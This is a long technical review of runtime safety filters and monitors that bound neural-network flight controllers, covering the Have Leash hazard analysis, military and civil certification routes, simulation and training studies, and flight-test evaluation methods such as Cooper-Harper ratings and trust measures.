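The analysis also traces the bad report to its source. The leader must check its own position before sending it, and the wingman must check it again on receipt. The leader must sample all parts of the report at the same moment, and the two aircraft need synchronised clocks. At 200 metres per second, if the leader's position is a tenth of a second older than the wingman's, the calculated distance between them can be wrong by 20 metres. If the wingman has no reliable position for the leader, it must follow a contingency plan, such as holding its path or flying to a distant point. Hobbs and colleagues admit that writing those plans is a substantial task.

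The exercise changed the design by showing that it needed more signals, including reports to the crew on the status of the network and on whose commands the control selector is passing on. The team also realised that the crew might have to redraw the geofence in flight. A filter can only keep an aircraft inside a fence if the aircraft starts far enough from the edge. The mathematics in the previous section assumes this, but the cockpit interface now has to check it before passing the new fence to the filter. The interface must also warn the crew if they are about to switch the filter back on during a violation.

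Desk analysis can therefore expose a failure that a design has no response to, while a response is still easy to add. It can't show how often the failure will occur or whether the response will work in time. Hobbs and colleagues don't specify the acceptable rates of missed detections and false alarms, how many times a second the filter must run, or how much noise and delay it must tolerate. No step of the method proves that the list of scenarios is complete, and they describe their tables as work in progress.

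### The layers of protection

Have Leash uses an optimising filter to maintain separation and enforce the geofence, with the envelope monitor and the safety pilot as backups. The monitor can also track load factor, roll rate and how fast the control surfaces move. If any variable passes its limit, a safety trip hands control to the pilot.

The safety pilot also watches for breaches of softer limits, which the designers use to shape the network's training but the filter does not enforce. For example, within 500 feet of the leader, the wingman should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail and fly no higher than the leader, so that the pilot can see it. It should also stay 50 feet clear of the path the leader flew over the previous minute, a rough approximation of the jet wash.

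Most faults end with the pilot in control. The control selector switches to the pilot if the filter stops sending output or reports a fault, or if the selector itself or the envelope monitor develops a fault. The pilot's commands would probably travel over two to four redundant paths. If the network stops sending commands, the filter uses the last one it received or, if it never received one, a continuation of the current manoeuvre.

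These layers only partly overlap. The envelope monitor doesn't check the distance to the leader, so a wingman could fly smoothly into the leader without exceeding any of the monitor's limits. If the filter fails while the wingman is on a collision course, only the safety pilot can prevent the collision.

Operating rules make that situation less likely. The aircraft fly by day, in clear weather, in an altitude band clear of terrain, and the leader flies a preplanned manoeuvre. If other traffic comes near, the safety pilot takes control. Early flights can replace the leader with a simulated aircraft whose position a ground station sends to the wingman, so there is no real leader to hit if the wingman manoeuvres wrongly.

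The test plan runs the filter with a scripted primary controller as well as with the network. This makes it easier to tell the filter's mistakes from the network's, although the script issues only commands its author thought of.

### Fitting a filtered network to the military criteria

A hazard analysis tells engineers what to build, but an airworthiness authority needs reasons to believe that they have built it. The US military's criteria are in a handbook called MIL-HDBK-516C. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, point out that the handbook relies on an unwritten argument:

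$$C_v \wedge V_v \ \therefore\ V_p$$

Here $C_v$ stands for the verified properties of the controller, $V_v$ for those of the vehicle, and $V_p$ for the safety and airworthiness properties that follow from them. With a neural network, engineers can't establish $C_v$. Rowanhill and colleagues replace the argument with another:

$$C'_v \wedge R_v \wedge V'_v \ \therefore\ V_p$$

The new term $R_v$ stands for the verified properties of the filter, and the primes mark sets of controller and vehicle properties that should be easier to verify. The "therefore" is inductive in both cases, so the evidence supports the conclusion but does not prove it.

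The team then reviewed the criteria for autonomous control in sections 14 (system safety) and 15 (computer systems and software) of the handbook. The handbook's usual methods could address all but two. Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan to verify every function of the system. With a filter, the main function to verify is keeping the aircraft within stated constraints, and Rowanhill and colleagues see no limitation in the filter argument for this criterion. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazardous events. The filter satisfies it only in part, because it covers only the hazards that its constraints rule out. For example, a filter that enforces separation and a geofence does not address whether the network might stall the aircraft.

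The team did not have time to analyse sections 4 and 6, which cover systems and control behaviour. Their omission leaves a large gap in a certification argument for a flight controller.

The argument is a tree of claims, with evidence at the end of each branch. The top claim is that any command leaving the filter, if the aircraft carries it out correctly, keeps the aircraft within its constraints now and for as long as the network and filter remain in control. That claim depends on several smaller ones: every network command passes through the filter, the filter finishes its calculation on time, the barrier functions suit the real aircraft, and a single command can satisfy all the barrier functions at once.

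Rowanhill and colleagues count 51 pieces of evidence, although the categories in their table add up to 55. Eleven are proofs or other mathematical analysis, and most of the rest are reviews, requirements analysis and simulation. The table has no category for flight tests. The list also describes evidence a future project would have to collect, so the work is a template for a certification case and not a completed one. It leaves hardware failures to the handbook's standard methods.

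With the template, a reviewer has to judge whether the barrier functions and the aircraft model behind them are right, rather than whether the network is safe. Engineers have conventional ways to examine the functions and the model.

### ASTM F3269 and architecture models

The standards body ASTM International addressed the same problem for unmanned aircraft in its standard F3269. The 2017 edition explains how to use the monitor-and-backup arrangement described earlier to bound the behaviour of an aircraft that contains "complex functions", which include neural networks. According to Cofer, the aim is to define monitors well enough for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to accept them as sufficient. A manufacturer could then keep changing the complex function and its sensors without recertifying the aircraft.

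Neogi, Young and Dill, in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, give NASA's conditions for such an arrangement to work:

- Engineers can state the safety property clearly and show that the monitor checks it correctly.
- The monitor is independent of the system it watches and interferes with it as little as possible.
- Conventional methods are enough to assure the monitor, and to a higher level than the system it watches.
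- An assured action exists that keeps the aircraft in a safe state or returns it to one.

Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, built tools to check conditions of this kind for its taxiing aircraft. Engineers describe the system in AADL, a modelling language for the architecture of embedded systems, and give each component a contract stating its assumptions about inputs and guarantees about outputs. The AGREE tool then checks that the contracts are compatible and that the safety property of the whole system follows from them.

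Suppose a monitor guarantees that it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline to within one metre, and the braking logic assumes an error no larger than that. If a monitor accurate only to two metres replaces it, the contract check fails before any aircraft moves. The network's contract can contain almost no guarantees, because the safety property shouldn't depend on the network. Another tool, Resolute, builds the assurance argument on the same architecture model.

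Two parts of the system decide what happens when something goes wrong. The selector picks the most trustworthy monitor, and the contingency manager orders the aircraft to slow down or halt. Collins generated both from formal specifications, with a proof that the software matches them. This removes a large class of programming errors, but if a specification were wrong, the software would be wrong too, even with a valid proof.

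### Where the civil rules stand

Civil regulators have not yet settled how to approve learned components, with or without a filter. A joint committee of two aviation standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing a machine learning standard since 2019, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target date while the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

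The first issue will not cover most learned flight controllers because it applies only to models that engineers train in advance on examples with known answers and then leave unchanged. Networks like those on the XQ-58A learned by trial and reward (reinforcement learning), which the committee has left for a second issue. EUROCAE plans an analysis of that gap for June 2027.

The draft also goes no higher than level C on aviation's design assurance scale, which runs from E up to A, the level for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Software that can fly an aircraft into the ground would normally belong at level A. The committee's 2025 overview focuses on data, training and verification of the model, and doesn't mention runtime monitors.

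The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved further towards learned control. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer reported in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA would at first accept only supervised learning done in advance, and nothing at levels A or B. On 3 June 2026 the agency published a proposed third issue of its guidance, which it describes as adding reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The consultation closed on 12 August, and the guidance is still a proposal.

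Bezzecchi and colleagues list runtime monitors among the methods that EASA is exploring as acceptable ways to show compliance, alongside formal analysis and automated test generation. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also suggests asking applicants how they will detect declining performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Such monitoring tracks a system over its service life, whereas a filter has to act within a fraction of a second.

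The FAA has no detailed rules for machine learning and works case by case. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* starts from existing safety requirements and separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. For learning systems, it raises the possibility of new rules on active performance monitoring or repeated certification, in a passage quoted in *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* (Military & Aerospace Electronics). Slides by the FAA (2024) list runtime assurance among the research that supports the roadmap, but this does not amount to accepting it as a means of compliance.

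The FAA has agreed to a method of compliance for one small neural network, a Collins function that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is assigned level D, and the FAA did not relax the requirements because it was only one part of a larger system. EASA takes the same position. This matters for filters because much of their appeal is the hope that a highly assured filter will let the network be assured to a lower level. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the two agencies' published positions, neither settles whether an independent filter can justify that reduction.

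*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) goes beyond the draft standard by developing a structured safety argument for a learned system at level A.

### The filter as the critical component

Critics can fairly say that runtime assurance moves the danger instead of removing it. Once the safety case depends on the filter, an error in the filter matters as much as an error in the network did before. The filter can also override correct commands from the network. Hobbs and colleagues require the filter to act only when necessary. To guard against faulty calculations, they ask for duplicate computation, reasonableness checks or a safety pilot ready to take over.

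Proponents accept that the filter is critical but argue that engineers know how to test a small, predictable program. Neogi and colleagues describe a NASA drone whose software chooses between actions such as hovering, landing and returning to the launch site. The team identified more than 90,000 possible test cases, narrowed them to 472 relevant failures, and removed duplicates to leave 92. It ran all 92 using flight logs and a simulator, fixed any design errors the tests exposed, and ran them again with independent verification of the results.

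Nobody could reduce a large network's possible inputs to 92 cases. The case for testing the filter instead is weaker for a fighter, because a filter that solves an optimisation problem many times a second is much harder to test than a table of landing options.

Shared sensors are a more serious problem. In Have Leash, a single state signal from the airframe feeds the network, the filter, the envelope monitor and the crew's displays. Suppose that two duplicate filter computers each fail in one flight hour in 10,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will fail together in about one hour in 100 million. If the shared position signal is wrong in one hour in 100,000, it will give both computers wrong data about a thousand times as often as both fail together. Adding a third computer would not help, because it would use the same signal.

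The reasonableness check catches only some of these errors. It would reject a position that jumps half a kilometre in an instant, but it would accept one that drifts by one metre per second, even though the error reaches 120 metres after two minutes.

Sensor faults also threaten aircraft with conventional autopilots, and designers already know how to guard against them with redundant sensors. They can choose sensors that fail in different ways, as Collins did with satellite navigation, inertial sensors and a camera. Collins's monitors are not fully independent, however, because the camera-based monitor can reset the satellite-based position and the inertial monitor starts from the better of the other two estimates. An error in one can therefore pass to another. In Have Leash, the crew's view out of the window is the independent check on the instruments.

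The remaining objection is that a filter protects only against hazards that someone has listed. Proponents have a good answer when the hazard is listed but its cause is not. A filter that enforces an altitude floor responds in the same way whether the network dives because of a flaw in its training, a corrupted weight or an input that nobody imagined. Engineers have to identify the floor in advance, but not every possible cause of a descent below it. Neogi and colleagues accordingly credit runtime assurance with reducing risks from hazards that were unknown at design time.

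That answer fails if nobody has listed the dangerous state or if the filter can't measure it. The Have Leash team knew about jet wash but placed it outside the filter's scope. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes a monitor whose safety rules engineers write by hand. The framework excludes intruding aircraft that nobody can predict or control, and its guarantee assumes that the monitor correctly identifies each violation before it happens.

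Avoiding one listed hazard can also lead to another. The quickest way to avoid the leader might take the wingman across the geofence. Neogi and colleagues warn that adding up the risk reductions from different actions can favour the wrong action, because a large reduction in a moderate risk may outweigh a smaller but more important reduction in a catastrophic risk. They also caution against quantifying these risks for systems that exist only as concepts.

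Have Leash assigns most of what the filter doesn't cover to the safety pilot, who handles jet wash, unexpected traffic, suspect instruments and anything outside the planned conditions. A drone with nobody on board would need another way to handle each of these. Hobbs and colleagues state that a test of this kind needs only part of the safety analysis that an operational system would.

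## Results from simulation

Simulation doesn't require a safety pilot, so engineers can let a filter fail, watch what the aircraft does and run the case again. How much they learn depends partly on how the simulated aircraft differs from the model inside the filter. If both use the same equations, a run checks the mathematics and the code but can't reveal an error in those equations.

### Filters on simulated fixed-wing aircraft

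Molnar and colleagues first tested their optimising filter on the same equations they had used to design it. This kinematic model describes an aircraft by its position, three attitude angles and speed, and its commands are forward acceleration, roll rate and pitch rate. It omits wind and assumes that angle of attack and sideslip are negligible. In the main scenario, a conventional controller flies a straight line at 161 metres per second while another aircraft approaches from the right, on course to collide after 25 seconds. The filter must keep the controlled aircraft at least 30 metres from the other aircraft and at least 15 metres from two geofence boundaries.

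With the version of the filter that can command bank, the aircraft sped up, climbed and turned left to avoid the traffic, then turned right to avoid the fences. It stayed within all three limits, but the filter never stopped intervening because the requested course led through the fence. A simpler version, which adjusts only the requested velocity and leaves an existing flight controller to follow it, also kept the aircraft within the limits but needed larger control inputs. Each result comes from a single scenario. Neither version enforced limits on attitude or commands, so the team kept both within reasonable bounds by tuning.

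The team's other test is more informative, because the simulated aircraft behaved differently from the filter's equations. The test used a model of the X-62A built from flight-test data, with time delays and separate linear equations for different flight conditions. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew this aircraft towards another one, and the filter changed the network's commands in time to avoid a collision. The simulation would stop if the X-62A exceeded its limits on angle of attack, load factor, control surface movement or several other quantities, but the team again prevented this by tuning the filter.

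The filter supervised a learned controller, but the network had the undemanding job of holding altitude, heading and speed. One success after tuning shows that a simple model can be good enough to avoid a collision, but not how often it will be. Molnar and colleagues call it a first step.

Mousavi and colleagues report how close their aircraft came to each limit. They designed a closed-form filter on a linear model of an aircraft at 25,000 feet and Mach 0.7, then ran it on a nonlinear six-degree-of-freedom model, in which the aircraft can move along and rotate about all three axes. The limits were 2 degrees per second of roll rate, 0.25 degrees of sideslip and 0.008 g of lateral (sideways) load factor. These limits are tiny for ordinary flight, so the run tests the filter's precision more than its ability to prevent an accident. A conventional controller followed roll-rate requests that peaked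 5% above the limit.

The simpler filter in the comparison can enforce only as many limits as there are independent controls. With ailerons and a rudder, it enforced the limits on roll rate and sideslip but not on lateral load, which reached 0.00975 g, 22% over its limit. Sideslip and lateral load both restrict the rudder, so the new filter calculates the range of rudder commands that each limit allows and applies the tighter bound. Roll rate then peaked at 1.984 degrees per second, sideslip at 0.248 degrees and lateral load at 0.00771 g, all within their limits.

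The comparison ran for 30 simulated seconds without wind, and the filter updated 100 times per second. The filter's proof applies only to the linear model. Roll rate and sideslip both came within 1% of their limits, so even a light gust might have pushed them over.

Single runs like these can't give failure rates. Zubyk's (2026) master's thesis at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, *Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control*, uses measures better suited to that purpose. It adds runtime monitoring to learned controllers that fly between waypoints, in nominal and disturbed conditions, and evaluates safety compliance, mission success rate and computing overhead. Zubyk presents the outcome as a trade-off between autonomous performance and assurance. Compliance and mission success need to be reported together, because a filter that kept the aircraft circling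 could comply perfectly without ever completing a mission.

### The Georgia Tech participant study

Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance*, studied how people work on board an aircraft with a filter. They analysed data from 27 participants, of whom 22 had never flown an aircraft. Each participant sat in a mock-up cabin and classified ships at sea while an "AI pilot" flew. Enemy ships had weapon zones that damaged the aircraft if it entered them. The AI pilot was a conventional control law, not a learned controller, and it steered a simplified aircraft towards waypoints. The study is therefore evidence about how people work with filters, but it does not test filters on neural networks.

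The AI pilot had four modes:

- It flew a fixed search pattern and went wherever the participant clicked.
- It treated clicks as requests and could refuse them.
- It steered around weapon zones by itself, using a path planner and an optimising filter.
- It suggested better search patterns for the participant to approve.

Participants flew every mode at two levels of difficulty, for a total of 216 trials. The easy level had 10 ships moving at 5 knots, and the hard level had 20 ships at 15 knots. The team varied the order to balance out learning and fatigue. It recorded aircraft damage, mission time, clicks, heart rate and eye movements. After each trial, participants rated their workload on a standard NASA questionnaire and answered one question about the scenario to test their situation awareness.

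As expected, the share of correct answers fell from 79% to 61% in harder trials, and ratings of mental demand rose by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* compared the filtered mode with the basic search pattern to measure the filter's effect. At the easy level, damage was negligible in both modes. At the hard level, the filter reduced typical damage but made missions longer, and participants complained of wide turns and sluggish manoeuvres. Results also became more consistent, as the spread of the middle half of participants on a combined score for damage and time shrank from 0.163 to 0.057.

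That measure of spread leaves out the worst quarter of results, where filter failures would appear. At the hard level, the optimisation program sometimes had no solution because weapon zones overlapped or closed in on the aircraft. The software gave no warning, and the aircraft flew on into a zone unless the participant noticed and rerouted it. Agbeyibor and colleagues attribute five outlying damage scores, in a condition with 27 trials, to this fault, and their plot omits five more extreme values. A filter that failed this often would be unacceptable on a real aircraft. The study still supports its narrower claim that the filter made a typical mission safer.

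Situation awareness also seemed to suffer. At the hard level, 70.3% of participants answered correctly after flying the basic mode, compared with 44.4% after flying the filtered mode. Over-reliance on the filter could plausibly explain both this drop and why some participants failed to step in when the filter failed. However, some of the drop may reflect a harder question, because the questions differed between modes. For example, one asked for the number of red targets, and another asked which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. Eye tracking showed no significant change in where participants looked.

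Participants were most frustrated by the mode that refused requests without explanation. They reacted much better to the filtered mode, which also overrode them but drew its planned path on the screen. This suggests that crews will accept a filter more readily if they can see what it is about to do, although the study did not test the display separately. In *Human-AI Collaboration Aboard Crewed Autonomous Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Aircraft*, Agbeyibor (2024) proposed a follow-up in which the AI pilot would adapt to the operator's attention to reduce the extra mission time.

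### Training with the filter active

Engineers can also switch on a filter while a network is still learning by trial and error. This keeps training safe, which matters most on real hardware. But the training data then never include the results of the network's bad commands. If the network commands a dive below the altitude floor and the filter pulls up, the data show a safe flight, so training does not discourage the command.

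Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of dependence in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. An ablation study removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. The team trained 880 networks, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, filter and training method, and tested each finished network 100 times. They ran the tests both with and without the filter. The tasks, none of which involved an aircraft, were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft under a speed limit that tightens as it approaches its target.

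The table shows average success rates for one learning algorithm and a switching filter that simulates its backup manoeuvre. During training, some networks lost a small amount of reward whenever the filter intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
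| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that networks "sometimes" come to depend on the filter. Changing only a network's random starting values could change whether it became dependent. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not rule it out.

A network can also depend on its filter without this showing in its success rate. In simulations with a switching filter that used a precomputed safe set, networks trained without the penalty docked in two dimensions 85% of the time with the filter and 83% without it. But the filter intervened in 242 of the 349 steps in an average run, and without it the networks broke a speed limit in about two-thirds of their steps. Networks trained with the penalty needed about one intervention per run and docked slightly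 more often, though they took twice as long.

The filter was not the only cause, since networks trained with neither a filter nor a penalty also broke the limits in about half of their steps. Nothing in their reward discouraged speeding. Hamilton and colleagues found that a well-designed reward mattered more than safe exploration. They also tried recording the filter's command in the training data as if the network had produced it. With one of the two learning algorithms, this produced pendulum controllers that lasted all 200 steps with the filter but only 65 on average without it.

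Frequent intervention weakens the safety case even if the filter is always on in flight. If every intervention had the same small chance of failing, the networks that needed 242 interventions per run would be over 200 times as risky as those that needed one.

Newer studies agree that controllers trained with only a filter can come to depend on it. In *CBF-RL* (2025), simulated agents trained this way reached their goals among obstacles while the filter was active but did much worse without it. Agents trained with both a filter and a safety term in the reward could manage without the filter. A filter can also become less necessary as training proceeds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a drifting car whose filter made heavy corrections at first and fewer later. The car learned faster than one without a filter. In *Learning When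 to Act* (2026), controllers that choose how long to wait between updates needed more frequent updates when both the filter and its penalty were removed, and on a simulated quadrotor one measure of deviation tripled.

Some researchers see no need to train the network to be safe without its filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter need not reduce a network's eventual performance. *FAITH* (2026) puts no safety term in the task reward and lets the network adapt to the filter's interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats it as critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, so that the network learns to avoid unnecessary overrides.

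This argument is good for performance but weaker for safety, because it relies on the filter working. The filters in the two 2026 papers are partly learned, which makes them harder to verify. Training through a filter also makes the network dependent on that filter. If engineers later enlarged the filter's buffer, the aircraft would respond to the network's commands differently than it did in training. For an aircraft, penalizing interventions seems worthwhile even though it may slow missions.

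Another approach builds the barrier conditions into the network's final layer, so it needs no separate filter. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, trained such a network to steer a point around three obstacles. Over five training runs it broke no constraints, and its average score for deviation from the requested commands was 226, where lower is better. A well-tuned optimising filter with a fixed setting scored 379, and a badly tuned one scored 1,095. An ordinary network with a filter added afterwards got stuck between obstacles more often, because the filter acted too late.

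The built-in version also kept Molnar and colleagues' kinematic aircraft inside its geofences. However, the network was learning to imitate velocity commands that had already been filtered, so this was a much easier test than supervising a controller that issues unsafe commands.

### What more simulation cannot fix

Simulation lets researchers count failures that nobody would risk in flight. Hamilton and colleagues could measure what happens without a filter only because a simulated crash does no damage. More runs also tighten the bound on the failure probability. By the same arithmetic as for failure-free flight hours, a thousand independent runs without a failure put the probability below 0.3% at 95% confidence, and a million put it below three in a million. Shield AI reports that its agents complete millions of simulated dogfights a day.

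These figures apply only to the simulated aircraft in the conditions the simulator generates. If the simulated aircraft responds to roll commands too quickly, it does so in every run, so more runs will not reveal the error. Testing the software on the aircraft's own hardware, as Shield AI does before flight, can expose slow calculations and faulty connections, but the air and the opponent are still simulated.

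Shield AI found such a gap on the X-62A. In early test flights, pilots noticed that the AI agent was too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to the distance from the other aircraft. Engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety. It doesn't give figures or explain why the agent was too aggressive. The simulator may have misrepresented how the aircraft flew, or it may have rewarded an approach that pilots consider dangerous.

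A safety filter might not have corrected this behaviour. A switching filter that enforced only the tests' 1,000-foot minimum separation would allow a fast approach as long as the aircraft could still turn away in time.

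## What test pilots and evaluators measure

To test a safety filter in flight, the crew must deliberately fly towards a limit and wait for the filter to act before recovering. If it doesn't act, the crew must still have time to recover manually. The team therefore tests the filter on the ground first, decides in advance when to break off, and approaches the limit in steps.

### Building up to the limit

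Ground tests end with hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which the filter runs on its flight computer while a simulator supplies the sensor signals. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* gives March 2017 as the end of this stage for a NASA drone with several monitors. The team also finished flights that month to measure how the aircraft itself responded. Flight tests of the filter began in May.

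A filter can be tested before it is allowed to control the aircraft. In Have Raider, an earlier Test Pilot School project with an autonomous wingman, the collision avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted. Hobbs and colleagues note that the safety pilot kept the aircraft apart. Such a recording shows whether the timing is sensible, but not whether the recovery works.

Collision tests can also begin with simulated traffic, as in the plan for Have Leash. Test teams call the traffic virtual if a person flies it in a ground simulator, and constructive if a computer program does. NASA combined live and virtual elements when it tested traffic avoidance for drones. The tests used a safety pilot and remote pilots who did not know the test conditions. The team flew scripted encounters with and without avoidance. The runs without avoidance show how close the aircraft would have come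 if nobody had acted.

An altitude floor can likewise exist only in software, thousands of feet above the ground. But a system that avoids terrain eventually has to be tested against real terrain, and the US Air Force and NASA had to plan for this when they tested automatic ground collision avoidance on an F-16 in 2009 and 2010. Skoog explains in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* that the team measured safety in time instead of distance, using available reaction time, which is how much longer the aircraft could delay its recovery and still clear the ground. Four seconds corresponds to about 70 metres of clearance in the 5-degree dive of the earlier worked example, and to about 270 metres in a 20-degree dive at the same speed. A fixed height that left ample time in the shallower dive would therefore be dangerous in the steeper one.

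The team simulated every run before flying it. The first runs over smooth terrain left at least four seconds of reaction time. In runs that recreated accidents, the team then cut this to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, or stopped at a longer time if the crew reached its comfort limit. The team had to rely on simulation for recoveries with less time than that.

On a typical mountain run, the pilot aimed the jet at a peak near Edwards Air Force Base and reported when it had reached the planned conditions. Control room staff counted down and monitored altitude, dive angle, bank, airspeed and the state of the system. If they called an abort before the automatic recovery began, the pilot squeezed the gun trigger to start a recovery and also recovered manually. After a successful recovery, the pilot waited until the jet had cleared the peak, then rated what the system had done.

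The X-62A has safety trips in addition to these precautions. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every flight test of AI on the aircraft had been in the "low risk" category, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. That rating is for the whole arrangement of trips, limits and safety pilot, so it would not apply to the same software on another jet.

### What makes an intervention acceptable

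Evaluators first check whether the limit held. This means little unless somebody challenged the limit, so in the X-62A filter tests by Singletary and colleagues, pilots made inputs meant to break the limits. Evaluators also compare the smallest margin with the predicted one. Suppose the filter was predicted to keep the jet 25 metres above the altitude floor. If the jet cleared the floor by only 5 metres, the filter's model of the aircraft was probably wrong. If it cleared the floor by 60 metres, the limit held but the filter may have acted too early.

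In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a proposal for small private aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) sort activations by cause. A warranted activation comes when little time remains to react, but before a manual recovery would require excessive skill or load factor. A nuisance activation comes earlier than the pilot wants, for predictable reasons, while the system is working as designed. An erroneous activation has no obvious cause, or comes far too early because of a fault such as a mistake in the terrain database. They rate a nuisance activation as a minor failure and an erroneous one as at least a major failure, because an erroneous activation can create a danger where there was none.

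A filter can enforce the limit at the right moment and still make the aircraft handle badly. Evaluators record the peak load factor and how quickly it builds, because a pilot who is looking over a shoulder when the aircraft reaches 5 g can be hurt. They look for oscillation when the pilot's and the filter's commands oppose each other. They also measure how much of each pilot request still reaches the aircraft. With the blended filter described earlier, a pilot at a clearance of 50 metres has 63% of normal authority, so getting a given change in load factor requires requesting a change about 1.6 times as large. This ratio varies with height, so the pilot may find that the feel of the stick keeps changing.

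When a recovery ends, the nose should not be so high that the aircraft is about to stall, and the pilot must know who is flying. LeClair and colleagues describe three ways to end a recovery: the autopilot stays on until the pilot disconnects it, it notifies the pilot and disconnects after a delay, or it returns to its previous setting. The moments after a takeover can also be confusing. Gray says of a safety trip on the X-62A that "you have to almost take a breath for a second", because things still seem to be getting worse before they slowly improve. A pilot who grabbed the controls then could interrupt a recovery that was working.

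A display can reduce such surprises. On the F-16, two chevrons on the head-up display move towards each other as a ground recovery approaches and meet when it is about to begin. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who said the chevrons helped them anticipate the system. The interviewers also saw a risk that a pilot who can see exactly how much room is left could use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground than before.

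### Rating scales and trust measures

Test pilots rate an aircraft's handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which dates from 1969 and runs from 1 (best) to 10. The team first defines a task and two standards of performance, desired and adequate. For example, the pilot might have to fly 50 metres above a floor, with errors under 5 metres for desired performance and under 15 metres for adequate. The pilot then considers whether the aircraft is controllable, whether adequate performance is possible with a tolerable workload, and whether the handling is satisfactory without improvement. Ratings of 1 to 3 mean the handling is satisfactory, and 4 to 6 mean the pilot can do the task but the deficiencies warrant improvement. Ratings of 7 to 9 mean the pilot cannot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload, and 10 means the pilot will lose control during part of the task.

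A rating applies only to its task, so pilots should rate the same task with the filter on and off. If the rating goes from 3 with the filter off to 5 with it on, the filter has made the aircraft harder to fly, even if the aircraft stayed within every limit. The result also depends on how close to the floor the team sets the task. A pilot who flies well above the floor will notice no difference, because the filter hardly acts there.

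A separate six-point scale rates pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive late and amplify the motion they are meant to stop. A rating of 1 means no tendency to oscillate. At 4, tight control sets off an oscillation, and the pilot has to ease off or abandon the task. At 5, the oscillation grows until the pilot releases or freezes the stick, and at 6, even normal control can start it. Airliner manufacturers routinely test for this. Lee (2000) reports in *Recent Experience in Flight Testing for Pilot Induced Oscillations (PIO) on Transport Aircraft* that Boeing developed a generic set of flight tests for it, beginning with the 777-200.

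Workload scales measure how hard the pilot had to work to get a good result. Pilots use the ten-point Bedford scale to rate how much attention they have left for other tasks. NASA's Task Load Index combines their ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance.

Trust is harder to measure, because pilots' questionnaire answers may not match how they use the system. In its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, DARPA, the US military's research agency, therefore looked for physical signs of trust. The programme's concept is for software to fly the dogfight while the pilot manages the wider battle from the cockpit. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes flights in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa, in which cockpit sensors recorded pilots' physiological responses.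 A simulator event in January 2023 then examined how well pilots and AI agents were aligned.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues, in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tested measures of pilots' trust in autonomy in live flight. Nine evaluation pilots each monitored an autonomous agent in a dogfight while also doing a mission management task. The team recorded eye movements, mental workload and performance on the task, on the reasoning that a pilot who trusts the agent can look away from it and attend to the other task.

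Looking away can also mean that the pilot trusts the agent too much. Highland and colleagues leave it to future work to sort measured trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. To do so, evaluators need to know how reliable the agent was at each moment, which eye tracking can't measure. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, by Smith and Schnell, describes a related experiment that added a system to guide pilots' attention. Task performance and trust rose, and workload fell. The experiment only simulated the agents' control during the manoeuvres, so the result doesn't show how reliable any learned controller is.

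Trust also changes with experience, so a single measurement can be misleading. Wang et al. (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of flight tests from 2021 to 2023 with an optionally piloted aircraft. They argue that models that treat trust as fixed don't capture how it forms and declines.

### Boundary-avoidance tracking

Most models of pilot behaviour assume that the pilot is trying to hold something steady, such as an altitude. Gray, the same test pilot, found that this did not match what pilots described after dangerous oscillations. One had been trying alternately not to hit the ground and not to lose control at low altitude. Gray (2005), in *Boundary-Avoidance Tracking*, proposed that pilots near a limit stop aiming for a target and start steering away from the limit, and that how hard they respond depends on the time left before they reach it:

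$$K = K_{\max}\,\frac{t_{\text{start}} - t_b}{t_{\text{start}} - t_{\text{full}}}, \qquad t_b = \frac{\text{distance to the boundary}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

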